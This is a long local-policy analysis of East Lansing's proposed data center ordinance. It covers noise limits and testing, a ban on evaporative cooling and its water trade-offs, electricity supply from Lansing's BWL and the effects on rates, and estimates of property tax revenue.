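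The study before construction is probably the most valuable, because repairs are slow. Prince William County's *Great Oak Update* (2024) traces the dispute over Amazon's data center from the first complaints in April 2022. The company put shrouds on its rooftop equipment, which reduced the noise by about 1 dBA. It then spent 11 months refitting fans and 14 months changing louvers. After two and a half years, the noise was "better but not resolved". Nelson Acoustics says residents who have lived with too much noise can become more sensitive to it, so a late fix has to reduce the noise more than an early one would have.

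An early study can model the future noise on a computer, measure the existing sound, or do both. Turner argues for measuring the existing sound, which costs a few thousand dollars. Otherwise, residents can say the area got louder and the county can say the reading is legal, with no record of the earlier sound level to settle the dispute.

The city should also tell its firm what load the data center must be running at during a test. The Georgia data center was drawing 120 kilowatts, less than 5 percent of its design load, which helps explain why nobody could hear its cooling. Epsilon reports this and says that forcing the equipment to full load risked serious damage. A study under those conditions reveals little about the noise from a busy data center in July. East Lansing's first test after construction could have the same problem if the operator has installed only a few of its computers.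 The yearly tests would correct for this if some took place on hot nights.

A yearly test can also miss a fan that starts rattling the month after. Prince William County relies on complaints instead. Its staff aim to be on site within 48 to 72 hours, according to the county's *Steady Tonal Noise*. East Lansing could use both methods, and Williamstown's draft already requires operators to have a complaint procedure.

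### What the proposal leaves open

The published accounts don't specify an averaging time, which can affect whether a reading is legal. Suppose a cooling unit runs at 50 dBA for 15 minutes of each hour and at 35 dBA for the rest. Its hourly average is about 44 dBA, which passes at night, but a 10-minute test during the loud period would show a violation. Mason's short-lived ordinance averaged over 24 hours, which would have hidden much more short-term noise. For continuous sources, Nelson recommends using the level of the quietest minute in ten, perhaps between 1 and 4 a.m., because the machine's noise continues when traffic pauses.

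Generators need their own rule. In Georgia, technicians ran two 3-megawatt diesel generators at full load for about half an hour. The frequency bands measured at the closest meter, some 250 feet away, add up to roughly 60 dBA and 75 dBC, including background noise. Those levels exceed East Lansing's daytime limits by 5 decibels for dBA and 10 for dBC. Under a national standard, the noise was also enough to be expected to cause moderately perceptible vibration in light walls and ceilings. The Indianapolis project that commissioned the study plans to put walls and buildings between its generators and the neighbors, which should reduce the noise. A parcel 330 feet wide would have less room for such barriers.

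Other towns have handled generator noise differently. Marana would exempt emergency generators from its limits altogether, an exemption one resident called "the loudest part". Williamstown would require generators to be in an enclosed building or the interior of the site, and would allow tests only on weekdays from 9 to 5. Wixom's proposal has the same test hours but also makes routine tests meet the noise limits. It is the best of the three for neighbors because it exempts generators only during power outages, which operators can't schedule, but complying would be expensive on a small lot.

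The accounts don't mention penalties either. Williamstown's draft caps the fine at $100 for each day of a violation, or $36,500 for a full year. Deep Green's modest project in Lansing would have cost $120 million, so an operator that size might pay the fine rather than reduce the noise. Prince William imposes rising civil fines, then misdemeanor charges if the noise continues. Marana could suspend or revoke a data center's business license, which an operator with paying customers would have to take seriously.

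## How would the rules limit water use?

The workgroup plans to prohibit evaporative cooling in data centers, and East Lansing Info reported on October 1 that the group was also interested in requiring closed-loop systems. Most of the water savings would come from the prohibition. A closed loop seals in the liquid that runs past the computers, but some pass their heat to an outdoor cooling tower, which can evaporate as much water as an older system would.

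### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the operator has to move outdoors. In an evaporative system, air or liquid carries the heat from the chips and passes it to water. Pumps send this warm water to a cooling tower, where it trickles down over plastic sheets while a fan draws air past it. A small part of the water evaporates and cools the rest, which goes back inside to absorb more heat.

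Most of the lost water evaporates from the tower. The minerals stay behind, so the operator also has to drain some water before scale builds up on the equipment. The East Lansing-Meridian Water and Sewer Authority, which supplies the city, lists its water's hardness as 100 to 125 parts per million in its *2025 Drinking Water Quality Report*. If three-quarters of that water evaporated, the hardness of the rest would be 400 to 500 parts per million. The operator replaces both the evaporated and the drained water from the city's supply.

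A closed loop with dry coolers works more like a car radiator. Pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and then through outdoor coils, while fans blow air across the coils. The liquid cools and returns to the chips without touching the air. The operator replaces only the liquid that leaks or that crews drain for maintenance, so one fill can last for years.

The loop has to circulate a lot of liquid because it doesn't cool by evaporation. A liter of water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius carries about 0.012 kilowatt-hours of heat, while a liter that evaporates removes about 0.67, nearly 60 times as much. A 24-megawatt data center, the size Deep Green proposed in Lansing, would have to circulate about 13 million gallons a day. But if the loop held 50,000 gallons, the same water would go around about 260 times a day.

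### How much water is at stake?

At full load, a 24-megawatt data center produces 576,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a day. If evaporation did all the cooling, the center would lose about 230,000 gallons of water a day. If it also drained one gallon for every three that evaporated, it would need about 300,000 gallons a day in total.

Bartley used a much larger example at the October preview. He said East Lansing and Meridian Township together use 11.6 million gallons a day, and that a data center asking for five million would be using "a huge amount of water compared to our overall use", East Lansing Info reported. Five million gallons is 43 percent of the two communities' combined daily use.

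The comparison may be even starker, because 11.6 million looks too high. The water authority pumped 1.9 billion gallons to the two communities in 2025, or 5.2 million a day. Meridian Township's *2024 Drinking Water Quality Report Available* (2025) gives 1.8 billion for the year before. These totals probably leave out water the authority buys from BWL for the southern part of the township, but that area is unlikely to use as much as the rest of the two communities combined.

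Bartley's figure is closer to the city's sewage flow. The city's sewage treatment plant handles about 12 million gallons on an average day, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing's Acting Director of Public Works Provides Infrastructure Update*, but the plant also serves MSU. If Bartley gave the sewage figure by mistake, a customer using five million gallons a day would nearly double the demand on the water plant.

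| Heat load | Water evaporated per day | Share of 11.6 million gallons | Share of 5.2 million gallons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 9,500 gallons | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 24 megawatts | 230,000 gallons | 2% | 4% |
| 74 megawatts | 700,000 gallons | 6% | 13% |
| 530 megawatts | 5 million gallons | 43% | 96% |

Five million gallons a day is near the top of the national range for data centers. According to the University of Michigan, some of the most water-intensive hyperscale centers need that much. A center would have to produce about 530 megawatts of heat to evaporate it all, or about 400 megawatts if a quarter of the water went down the drain instead.

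East Lansing's industrial land almost certainly couldn't hold the 530-megawatt data center in Bartley's example. The data center planned for Saline Township needs 1,400 megawatts, and its developer sought to rezone 575 acres. At that ratio, 530 megawatts would need about 220 acres, and East Lansing has only 15 to 20 acres of industrial land. A developer could build more densely, but even at Deep Green's unusually high density, the building would exceed the workgroup's limit of 500,000 square feet. Bartley's example is therefore a warning about what might follow a large rezoning.

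A 74-megawatt data center better represents what might be built under the current zoning map. The University of Michigan's planned center near Ypsilanti would put about 100 megawatts into 220,000 square feet. At that density, a four-story building of 162,000 square feet, which might fit on one East Lansing parcel, would draw about 74 megawatts. If it used evaporative cooling, it could use 13 percent as much water as the authority now pumps, so the ban could matter even if the council never rezoned any land.

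These figures are upper estimates, since many operators evaporate water for only part of the year. Local utility officials expected the Ypsilanti project to use about 200,000 gallons a day, The Driller reported, about a fifth of what it would take to cool 100 megawatts entirely by evaporation. A university official put the figure at up to 500,000. The lower number could be for an average day and the higher one for a hot day, though neither account includes this explanation.

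### Hot days and Michigan's climate

A dry cooler can't cool its liquid below the outside air temperature, and in practice the liquid stays several degrees warmer. On a humid 90°F afternoon, the liquid might return at about 100°F. A cooling tower could return it at around 80°F, because evaporation cools it below the air temperature. If the computers need cooler liquid than the dry cooler can supply, the operator has to run chillers, whose compressors use a lot of electricity.

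Michigan's weather makes this less of a problem than it would be farther south. Temperatures around Lansing stay below 80 degrees for most of the year and on many summer nights. Concentrate's *U-M's energy-saving Modular Data Center cools down computing costs* describes an older center in Ann Arbor that cooled its computers with outdoor air whenever the temperature was below 80 degrees. That center was only the size of three shipping containers, and today's densely packed chips need more cooling, but outdoor air is just as useful to a closed loop. Humidity also weakens the case for cooling towers in Michigan, since water evaporates less readily into damp air.

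Aurora, Colorado, has already banned evaporative cooling at future data centers, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). Evaporative cooling works well in Aurora's dry air, so the ban probably reduces efficiency more there than it would in East Lansing. Water is also scarcer in Aurora, which makes that loss easier to justify.

The extra electricity that closed-loop cooling uses is hard to quantify. The University of Michigan reports a gap in public data on energy and water use by type of cooling, but says that closed-loop chillers use less water and more energy than evaporative systems, and currently cost more. *Data Centers, Water, and Energy* (Harrington, Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a guide for local governments in Minnesota, describes the same trade-off.

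As a rough example, if dry cooling added 10 percent to the electricity use of a 24-megawatt data center, the center would use about 58,000 more kilowatt-hours a day. It would save 230,000 gallons of water a day, so each gallon saved would take about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. In Michigan, the actual increase in electricity use could be well below 10 percent over a year and well above it on a July afternoon.

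Generating the extra electricity also takes water, because most American power plants boil water to make steam. Data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 211 billion through their electricity use, according to figures cited by the University of Michigan. If they had all stopped using water on site but needed over 8 percent more electricity as a result, their total water use would have risen. The threshold would be higher for a center that would otherwise rely wholly on evaporation, because it has far more water to save than the average center. The power plants are rarely in the town that hosts the data center, so the ban would still protect East Lansing's own supply.

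The timing of water use strengthens the case for a ban. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that peak demand is the overlooked constraint, and that many American communities lack the capacity to meet it on the hottest days. A bill analysis for the California Legislature reports that the ratio of peak to average use at data centers can be at least double that of other large water users. A center that evaporates water only in hot weather could use a modest amount each year and still need large pipes and pumps that go nearly unused all winter. East Lansing's ban would shift that summer peak from the water system to the electrical system.

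### What counts as evaporative?

The workgroup will have to define "evaporative". Some dry coolers spray water or wet a pad on hot days to cool the incoming air. They use far less water over a year than a cooling tower, but they use it when demand is already high. A Michigan draft ordinance that Planet Detroit described would allow "air, hybrid, or closed-loop cooling methods", and hybrid systems commonly evaporate some water. If East Lansing wants to forbid this limited evaporation too, its ordinance should do so explicitly.

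The city could cap daily water use instead of banning evaporative cooling entirely. A one-megawatt center that relied on evaporation would lose about 9,500 gallons a day, which would add very little to demand on the water system, so supply alone is a weak reason to ban evaporative cooling at a center that small. A cap would let an operator evaporate a little water on the hottest afternoons, when demand for electricity is also high. The ban is easier to enforce, though, because an inspector can see whether a building has a cooling tower.

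The limits on water use could also conflict with the limits on noise. Dry coolers need many fans, and the draft's night noise limits are already hard to meet on small parcels. The conflict is worse in the text from Howell Township, between Lansing and Detroit, which forbids both cooling systems that "utilize large volumes of water" and those that are "heavily fan reliant". It gives priority to immersing the computers in plant-based oil, but the oil only carries heat away from the chips. The operator still has to get rid of that heat, usually with fans or evaporation.

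Deep Green's plan to supply its waste heat to BWL's hot water system was one way to avoid this. A data center in East Lansing could do the same only if it had a large customer for heat nearby, and it would need another way to get rid of heat whenever its computers produced more than that customer wanted.

### Who supplies the water?

East Lansing and Meridian Township jointly own the authority that pumps and treats their water, and each runs its own pipes. The water comes from the Saginaw Aquifer, a layer of sandstone roughly 150 to 400 feet underground, according to the authority's *Wellhead Protection Plan* (2025). The system has 29 active wells and serves 58,600 residents and businesses. The authority bought three more wells from BWL in 2024 and expected two to be running in 2026, but it planned no other new wells or major expansions.

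The plant may have considerable spare capacity. A MapQuest listing gives its capacity as 15 million gallons a day, almost three times what it pumped on an average day in 2025. But a business directory is weak evidence, and the plant needs a reserve for summer peaks and fires. In September 2025 the authority was about to begin a study of the system's future needs, according to ELMWSA's *Annual Highlights Report* (2025). That study would be a much better basis for deciding how much water a new customer could have.

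State law also sets some limits. According to the University of Michigan, the state's Safe Drinking Water Act requires public utilities to keep enough capacity for their existing customers. A developer who drilled a private well instead would need state approval for pumps able to draw at least 70 gallons a minute. A 24-megawatt center cooled by evaporation would need more than twice that. The state's review concerns harm to nearby streams and rivers, so it would not replace a local cooling rule.

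Charging for water could discourage its use, but probably not enough to replace the ban. In fiscal 2020, an East Lansing household using 5,000 gallons a month paid $86.91 for water and sewer service, according to East Lansing Info's *Why Are East Lansing's Water and Sewer Rates Higher Than Meridian Township's?*. At that rate, 230,000 gallons a day would cost about $4,000. The extra electricity in the 10 percent example would cost $5,800 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so evaporation would still be cheaper. An operator could also ask for a discount on the sewer charge, since evaporated water never reaches the sewer.

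### Wastewater and coolant

East Lansing owns the sewage plant. Meridian Township's *Public Works* page says the city treats all of the township's sewage under contract. The collection system is almost 100 years old and has overflowed in heavy rain just upstream of the plant. The city received $31 million in financing for work that included a relief sewer and new equipment where sewage enters the plant, according to EPA (2024).

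A 24-megawatt data center with a cooling tower would produce roughly 75,000 gallons of wastewater a day, less than 1 percent of what the plant treats. The wastewater's contents would be a bigger concern than its volume. The University of Michigan warns that evaporative systems can produce wastewater with altered acidity and high concentrations of treatment chemicals, including biocides that control *Legionella* bacteria. Some local treatment plants aren't equipped to handle these chemicals. The city may be able to require a pretreatment permit, and the proposed ban would remove most of the problem.

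Operators add corrosion inhibitors to the water in a closed loop, and in Michigan they often add antifreeze to keep the outdoor coils from freezing during a winter shutdown. If a pipe bursts, thousands of gallons of this mixture could reach the ground above the aquifer that supplies the city. Barriers and leak detectors can easily reduce this risk, and the wellhead plan already lists special permits among the ways to protect groundwater. East Lansing could require each applicant to state what is in the coolant, how much there is, and where it will go when the operator drains the loop.

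### Ypsilanti turns off the tap

A water utility can also refuse service, as the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority (YCUA) did on April 22, 2026. Its 12-month moratorium covers water and sewer service for hyperscale and mid-size data centers and other large computing facilities, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*. During that time, the utility won't reserve capacity for them or promise them future service in "will-serve" letters. It planned to use outside experts for its studies and publish quarterly updates. Data centers seeking service would pay costs of the work, according to YCUA (2026).

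WEMU's *YCUA Board of Commissioners approves data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous, though one commissioner admitted some hesitation. Stumbo, a YCUA commissioner and the township's supervisor, said two large data centers "could take our capacity just like that".

The two proposed data centers could together take only about a third of the utility's spare wastewater capacity. The utility's director, Luke Blackburn, estimated that its wastewater plant had four to five million gallons a day to spare. The university's project might use up to 500,000 gallons a day, and another center proposed in Augusta Township might use a million. Blackburn had also said in 2025 that supplying the university's center with 200,000 gallons a day "would not impact at all" the utility's ability to serve residents (WEMU, 2025).

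The university used those earlier remarks in a letter it sent the day before the vote. 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'* reports that the letter argued a utility may suspend service only for reasons such as documented capacity limits, public health or real financing problems. The letter also objected that the moratorium singled out data centers by name while other customers could still connect. Blackburn replied that YCUA had acted lawfully. The letter is one side's legal argument, but its complaint about evidence is strong. YCUA's better defense is that its wastewater plan dated from 2018 and needed an update before the utility made large commitments.

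The refusal has not stopped the project. Ypsilanti Township reports that the university's regents approved it 7 to 1 on November 19. The moratorium is due to end in April 2027, and a center that takes years to build may not need much water before then.

East Lansing's proposed ban is easier to defend because it regulates how a building uses water and still lets a data center connect to the water supply. But the ban, like the rest of the zoning ordinance, probably wouldn't apply to MSU. The university has its own water system, so the city couldn't withhold water to stop an MSU data center from using cooling towers. MSU sends its sewage to the city's plant, though, which could give East Lansing some say over what the towers discharge.

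## Who would supply the electricity, and who would bear the cost?

The workgroup proposes that data centers in East Lansing get their power from BWL, the City of Lansing's utility. The rule would probably change little, because BWL already requires its largest customers to buy all their electricity from it. A data center's effect on other customers' bills would depend mostly on its contract with BWL, and East Lansing has no vote on those contracts.

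### A utility that belongs to the city next door

BWL had electric customers in East Lansing and eight other municipalities and townships outside Lansing, according to WKAR's *Local leaders call for wider BWL board representation* (2014). East Lansing Info has called BWL the major electric utility for East Lansing's residents, which suggests that it doesn't serve all of them. It is unclear whether all eight of the city's industrial parcels are in BWL's territory.

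Eight voting commissioners representing the City of Lansing govern the utility, according to the Lansing Board of Water & Light's *Governance*. They also set its rates. The Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's energy regulator, oversees the rates of investor-owned utilities such as Consumers Energy and DTE, but not those of city-owned utilities.

The Lansing Board of Water & Light (BWL) filed its rate proposals with Lansing's city clerk on May 27, 2026, and held public hearings on August 1 and 4, according to its *Proposed Electric, Water, Steam, Hot Water and Chilled Water Rate Changes* (2026). Its commissioners approved the increases on August 11, and a household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month has paid $2.16 more since October 1, according to its *BWL Board of Commissioners Approves Rate Increases* (2026).

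BWL also contributes to Lansing's budget. Altmann put the amount at $25 million a year in 2025 and complained that East Lansing's customers were subsidizing Lansing. A data center would add to that amount. At BWL's published rate for very large customers with steady demand, a 24-megawatt center running at full load would pay about $22 million a year before surcharges. BWL's commissioners have referred to a 6 percent payment to Lansing, which would come to about $1.3 million if it applies to revenue. Lansing would receive this payment even if the data center, with its noise and substation, were in East Lansing.

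### How East Lansing lost its seat

After a massive ice storm in December 2013, suburban customers complained that BWL had communicated poorly. Lansing's voters responded by adding three non-voting suburban members to the board, as Lansing City Pulse's *Proposed Lansing City Charter goes to voters in November* recounts. East Lansing's first member, Robert Nelson, joined in 2015 and resigned two years later because BWL wouldn't join a program that helped low-income customers with their bills. BWL eventually changed its position, and Nelson believes his protest had some effect.

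East Lansing's BWL seat came into question after Altmann, then a councilmember, proposed in March 2025 that the city look into a city-owned utility that would buy wholesale power and resell it to residents. The city could then keep the revenue and use it to bury power lines. Brian Jeffries, who chaired the commission rewriting Lansing's charter, thought a possible competitor shouldn't have access to BWL's finances and management information. He called this "a huge conflict of interests", according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing May Lose BWL Representation*.

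Jeffries also cited poor attendance. East Lansing Info found that East Lansing's member, Jean-Richard Beauboeuf, had missed four commission meetings in a row, but minutes in Lansing Board of Water & Light's *Regular Board Meeting Agenda* (2025) show that he was attending again by September 2025. The concern about a conflict was more serious, although East Lansing had not even studied the idea. The commission's remedy also removed the members for Delta Township and the smaller townships.

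Lansing's voters decided on the whole charter in a single vote in November 2025, and most of its changes were to take effect on January 1, 2026, according to the City of Lansing's *Your Charter. Your Choice!* (2025). On January 1, BWL moved Beauboeuf, whose term was to end in June 2027, to its list of *Former Non-Voting Advisory Members* (2026).

A committee reviewing East Lansing's charter proposed that the city seek a vote in any regional authority that serves or taxes its residents. Jeffrey Hank, the committee's former vice chair, argued for this in The State News' *Lansing and East Lansing Charter Amendment Proposals are at Odds* (2025). But the three amendments voters adopted in August 2026 concerned election procedures and the city manager, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Election Results*. In any case, an East Lansing charter couldn't create a seat on a Lansing board.

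When residents at the October preview worried about their electricity rates, Altmann told them the city now had no representation or leverage on the board, East Lansing Info reported. The city lost a source of early information when it lost its seat, but its member never had a vote, and public pressure has recently achieved more than the seat did.

In November 2025 a BWL committee advanced a resolution that would have let the general manager sign contracts with data centers without the board's approval. The board then received 16 emails about the contracts, including one from an East Lansing resident, and most of the writers wanted the commissioners to keep their authority. BWL removed the resolution from its agenda, and the board kept control of data center rates, according to WKAR's *BWL scratches controversial resolution dealing with data centers* (2025).

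Lansing's new charter also gives the public more chances to apply such pressure. It requires two hearings on a rate increase instead of one, and the general manager or a deputy must meet with the public at least four times a year.

### What would the requirement achieve?

The workgroup may want to stop developers from building private power plants, but naming BWL as the supplier wouldn't necessarily do that. Deep Green would have been a BWL customer in Lansing, and its site would still have had a gas-fueled power plant because BWL planned to generate electricity there. If East Lansing objects to power plants near homes, its ordinance should restrict them directly, whoever owns them.

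For the biggest data centers, the rule would mostly repeat BWL's own terms. Under those terms, a customer that takes power through a dedicated substation must sign a contract for its "entire electric service requirements" at the site.

The city also probably can't use a zoning ordinance to dictate a company's electricity supplier. The Michigan Zoning Enabling Act lets a city regulate how people use land, and the choice of utility doesn't change how a building looks or sounds. The city could argue that it needs to know the local grid can carry the load, but that would only justify requiring proof of adequate service, whoever the supplier is.

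If one of the industrial parcels is outside BWL's territory, a data center there might have no lawful way to comply with the rule, and a developer could use that to support an exclusionary zoning claim. The city could avoid this problem by requiring a written service commitment from whichever utility serves the site.

The proposal is also somewhat at odds with Altmann's interest in a city-owned utility. BWL's contracts with its largest customers last at least 10 or 15 years, so a new East Lansing utility might start without what could be the city's biggest electricity customer.

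### How one customer changes everyone's bill

Much of a utility's spending goes to power plants, substations and wires, which it has to pay for whether or not it sells more electricity. If a new customer uses equipment the utility already has and pays more than its power costs to supply, other customers have less of those fixed costs to cover.

BWL has a market-based rate that makes this contribution explicit. It is for new loads of at least 30 megawatts. The customer pays the market price for energy and capacity, plus the cost of transmission and of any equipment BWL adds to serve it. BWL then adds a "system contribution charge", which its 2026 proposal raised from 10 to 15 percent. In BWL's example, the market and transmission costs come to $46.03 per megawatt-hour, and the contribution adds $6.90. (The example's printed total of $50.63 seems to be left over from the old 10 percent charge.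 The correct sum is $52.93.)

A 30-megawatt data center running at 90 percent of capacity would use about 237,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it would contribute about $1.6 million. The October rate increase should bring in $6.7 million over the remaining nine months of BWL's fiscal year, or about $8.9 million over a full year. The data center's contribution would cover less than a fifth of the full-year amount. If BWL shared the benefit in proportion, a typical household would save about 40 cents a month.

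Other customers' bills can rise if a data center forces the utility to build or buy expensive supply. BWL charges most customers an average power cost through their energy rates. The base is 3.61 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a separate adjustment passes on any difference between that base and the actual cost. Suppose BWL sells 2 million megawatt-hours a year at the base cost. A 100-megawatt data center running at 90 percent of capacity would add 788,000 megawatt-hours a year. If BWL had to pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for that extra power, the average would rise to about 4 cents, and a household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.97 more each month, almost as much as the October increase.

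The data center would also pay about $28 million a year above the base power cost, under BWL's fixed rate for new loads of 30 megawatts or more. Existing customers would pay about $8 million more because of the higher average power cost. They could still save money overall, but only if new equipment for the data center cost less than the difference and the board used the gain to hold down other rates.

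Customers on the market-based rate pay the market price for power themselves, and the power-cost adjustment doesn't apply to them. Under the fixed rate, households share the risk of changes in power costs.

Dick Peffley, BWL's general manager, told commissioners in November 2025 that new customers would pay for their own infrastructure and that rates would rise less than forecast as those customers used more power. He also told them that BWL might need to buy power from outside its territory if enough large customers came. BWL was seeking 400 megawatts from a plant in Niles, Michigan, and would have to join a second regional power market to get it.

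BWL is small enough that one large data center could transform it. Peffley put its total load at 500 megawatts, 21 percent of it renewable, and said a 1,000-megawatt data center would cut the renewable share to 5 percent; state law requires 50 percent in 2030. East Lansing has no room for a project that size, but its zoning can't protect residents from the effects of data centers built elsewhere. They could share the cost of one that BWL served, and the 1,400-megawatt center planned for Saline Township would draw on the wider power market. That center would need power equal to more than 4 percent of the state's 2024 generating capacity, based on figures from the University of Michigan.

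### What BWL's contracts require

A contract can require a data center to keep paying for equipment that BWL built to serve it. BWL bills large customers partly on "demand", their highest 15-minute use in a month, because BWL has to keep that much capacity ready. If a customer's use falls, BWL still bills the customer for a percentage of its highest demand in the previous 11 months.

| BWL rate | Who can use it | Shortest contract | Demand billed after use falls | Minimum bill |
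|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial, steady use | Customers taking higher-voltage power | None listed | At least 50% of recent peak | $340 a month |
| Extra large, steady use | Customers with a dedicated substation | 10 years | At least 50% | $545 a month |
| Economic development, fixed price | New loads of 30 megawatts or more | 15 years | At least 50% | Based on 30 megawatts, after five years |
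| Economic development, market price | New loads of 30 megawatts or more | 15 years | 100% | Set in the contract |

BWL proposed these terms in May 2026. Its August announcement doesn't list every change the board approved, but the terms were part of the same filing.

A 24-megawatt data center on the extra-large rate would pay $948,000 a month in demand charges. If it switched off its computers, it would still owe half that amount each month for the next 11 months. After that, the minimum bill would be $545.

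The exit payment covers some of the remaining risk. A customer that closes before its first contract ends must pay the remaining book value of any equipment BWL built specifically for it. BWL's recent substations have cost between $28 million and $37 million each. If a dedicated substation cost $32 million and BWL wrote it off evenly over 40 years, an operator with a 10-year contract would owe $28 million if it left after five years. If it left after 11 years, it would owe nothing, although $23 million would still be on BWL's books. The payment also excludes equipment that BWL built to serve both the data center and others.

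Peffley described much better protection in WKAR's *BWL in talks for 20-year contract* (2026). Deep Green would have paid for all its infrastructure before the project started, so there would have been "no legacy cost" even if it left the day after opening. BWL also wanted a 20-year contract, twice the minimum for customers with a dedicated substation. Peffley said the company would pay the published rate with no discount, but that BWL was adding stipulations to protect other customers.

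Payment in advance is safer than an exit fee, which a bankrupt company might never pay. The published rate sheets require neither advance payment nor collateral such as a bank guarantee. BWL can negotiate both, but East Lansing would rely on the skill and good faith of another city's utility.

The published terms are weakest for small data centers, the kind most likely to fit in East Lansing. A center of a few megawatts might not need its own substation. It could then use the large commercial rate, which lists no minimum contract or exit payment. The possible loss would be smaller, but BWL might still have to upgrade nearby lines or transformers for the center.

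### How the state protects Consumers Energy's customers

In November 2025 the state commission approved a plan for Consumers Energy to treat large data centers differently from other customers, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulator approves plan to shield residential customers* (2025). A data center that signs up for too much power can reduce its contracted capacity only once, by up to 10 percent, with four years' notice. If its demand exceeds the contract by a megawatt or more, the utility may suspend service, as National Law Review explains.

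BWL's rates are looser on the first point. After a year of lower use, a customer on the extra-large rate could pay demand charges on a fraction of what it once used. Its market-based rate is stricter because BWL bills for 100 percent of the customer's recent peak, and the contract sets the minimum bill.

The larger difference is that Consumers Energy faces outside review. Before each large customer takes service, the utility must show the commission that other customers aren't paying to connect and serve it. This happens *ex parte*, without a contested hearing, so opponents have little chance to test the utility's numbers, but someone outside the utility still examines them. BWL's commissioners review their own utility's deals, and they represent a city that receives a share of the proceeds.

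The state's protections are also incomplete because the commission didn't decide how utilities should divide shared costs between data centers and households. It left the effects on long-term power planning and clean energy standards to other cases, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC Approves Terms of Service Between Consumers Energy and Data Centers* (2025). A data center could pay for its own substation and still raise power costs for everyone.

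The League of Women Voters' Lansing chapter urged BWL's board to consider the same risks and protections before signing any data center contract. BWL could voluntarily adopt the state's terms, including an independent review of each contract. East Lansing could reasonably ask it to do so at the next rate hearing.

### Can households absorb higher bills?

East Lansing's planning staff warned in May that households in nearly half of Michigan's census tracts already spend 10 percent of their income on energy. The U.S. Department of Energy considers energy costs a burden at 6 percent of household income, East Lansing Info reported.

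The staff figure looks too high if it describes average households. BWL's typical residential customer now pays $105 a month for electricity, or about $1,260 a year. Even if heating brought the total to $3,000, a household would have to earn $30,000 or less for that to be at least 10 percent of its income. Average incomes in most neighborhoods are well above that, so the figure may cover only low-income households within each tract. The city should find out what the figure measures before using it to justify a rule.

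The concern behind it is still reasonable. BWL has raised its average electric rates five times since November 2022, by about 20 percent in total. It attributes the latest increase to aging equipment, new substations and computer security, not to data centers. Bartley said in May that utility costs were rising generally and that data centers had contributed in some cities. A further $1.97 a month would take about 0.1 percent of a $20,000 income. Few households would become burdened because of that alone, but it would add to four years of increases.

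### What the city can control

East Lansing can't set BWL's rates or write its contracts. Local government decides where a data center goes and whether to approve its construction, because the state commission has no authority to do either.

The city can use zoning to require minimum distances and screening for substations, restrict on-site power plants, limit generator testing, and require fire protection around large batteries. A dedicated substation would take up much of a 2.5-acre parcel, so the ordinance should state whether one may be built next to a home.

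The city can also require disclosure. An application should state the data center's maximum demand in megawatts, how quickly that demand will grow, and what BWL must build to meet it. Residents could then tell which BWL rate is likely to apply, including whether the project reaches the 30-megawatt threshold. The city could also make the special use permit conditional on written confirmation from BWL that it has the capacity and that the developer has paid for the upgrades. State law already requires every electricity supplier, including city-owned ones, to show each year that it has enough resources planned four years ahead, but that doesn't guarantee that the line on a particular street is big enough.

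Altmann's remark about leverage understates the city's position, because BWL wants large customers and can't connect one in East Lansing unless the city permits the building. Local land use rules hurt the utility in 2025, when a six-month solar moratorium blocked a BWL project and put $9.2 million in tax credits at risk.

East Lansing can use its permits to demand better information and safer equipment from one project, but not to stop BWL from serving a data center in another town and spreading part of the cost across East Lansing's bills. Peffley said BWL had plenty of other customers and would "just go to the next one" if Lansing rejected Deep Green.

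## How do tax revenue, closure and secrecy enter the plan?

A data center can raise electricity bills across a region, but only the local governments where it is located collect its property taxes. In March, Councilmember Singh worried that a moratorium could deprive East Lansing of a broader tax base and a package of community benefits while the city faced a deficit.

The deficit has since almost disappeared. In April the city manager proposed a budget that would spend $52.6 million from the general fund, which the council can spend on any department, and leave a $1.7 million shortfall, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Leaders Eye Cuts, Revenue Options to Close Budget Gap*. East Lansing Info's *Council Approves Nearly Balanced Budget for Next Fiscal Year* reported that the shortfall had fallen to about $35,000 by the time the council adopted the budget.

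Some of that improvement came from new assumptions. The city now counts on more than $500,000 in grants and over $100,000 in savings because it expects new employees to need cheaper health plans. Mayor Altmann warned that by budgeting this way the city had lost "a buffer for when bad things happen". He had earlier put the structural deficit, the lasting gap between regular income and spending, at more than $4 million, according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing City Council Presented With Nearly Balanced Budget*. But the city has tended to be too pessimistic in its budgets. The previous year's planned deficit of over $2 million was on course to become a surplus of about $900,000.

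The city's income tax is a bigger worry. It nets more than $10 million a year and expires in 2030 unless voters renew it. Mayor Pro Tem Chuck Grigsby thinks residents would currently give renewal a "hard no", according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Officials Begin Laying Groundwork for Income Tax Renewal Campaign*. Singh's argument is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for this year's budget, which a data center approved in 2027 couldn't have helped.

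### What would a data center pay?

Michigan's property tax starts from half of a property's market value. The rate is in mills, each equal to $1 of tax per $1,000 of taxable value. The City of East Lansing's *Notice of Public Hearing, East Lansing City Council* (2026) proposed 16.3552 mills for this year, of which 12.5362 pay for general operations and the rest for trash collection and the library.

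Suppose a company built a data center for $120 million, the price of Deep Green's project in Lansing. A tax of 12.5362 mills on half that amount, $60 million, would raise about $752,000 a year.

That figure is too high because computers lose value quickly. According to the University of Michigan, assessors value servers and network equipment at 60 percent of their installed cost in the first year and only 8 percent at seven years old. The table applies those percentages to two hypothetical centers. The smaller has $40 million in land and buildings and $80 million in equipment, and the larger has $50 million and $250 million. Neither replaces any computers, and the buildings hold their value.

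| Step | $120 million center, year 1 | Same center, equipment 7 years old | $300 million center, year 1 | Same center, equipment 7 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | $40 million | $40 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Equipment after depreciation | $48 million | $6.4 million | $150 million | $20 million |
| Taxable value (half the total) | $44 million | $23.2 million | $100 million | $35 million |
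| City operating tax | $552,000 | $291,000 | $1.25 million | $439,000 |
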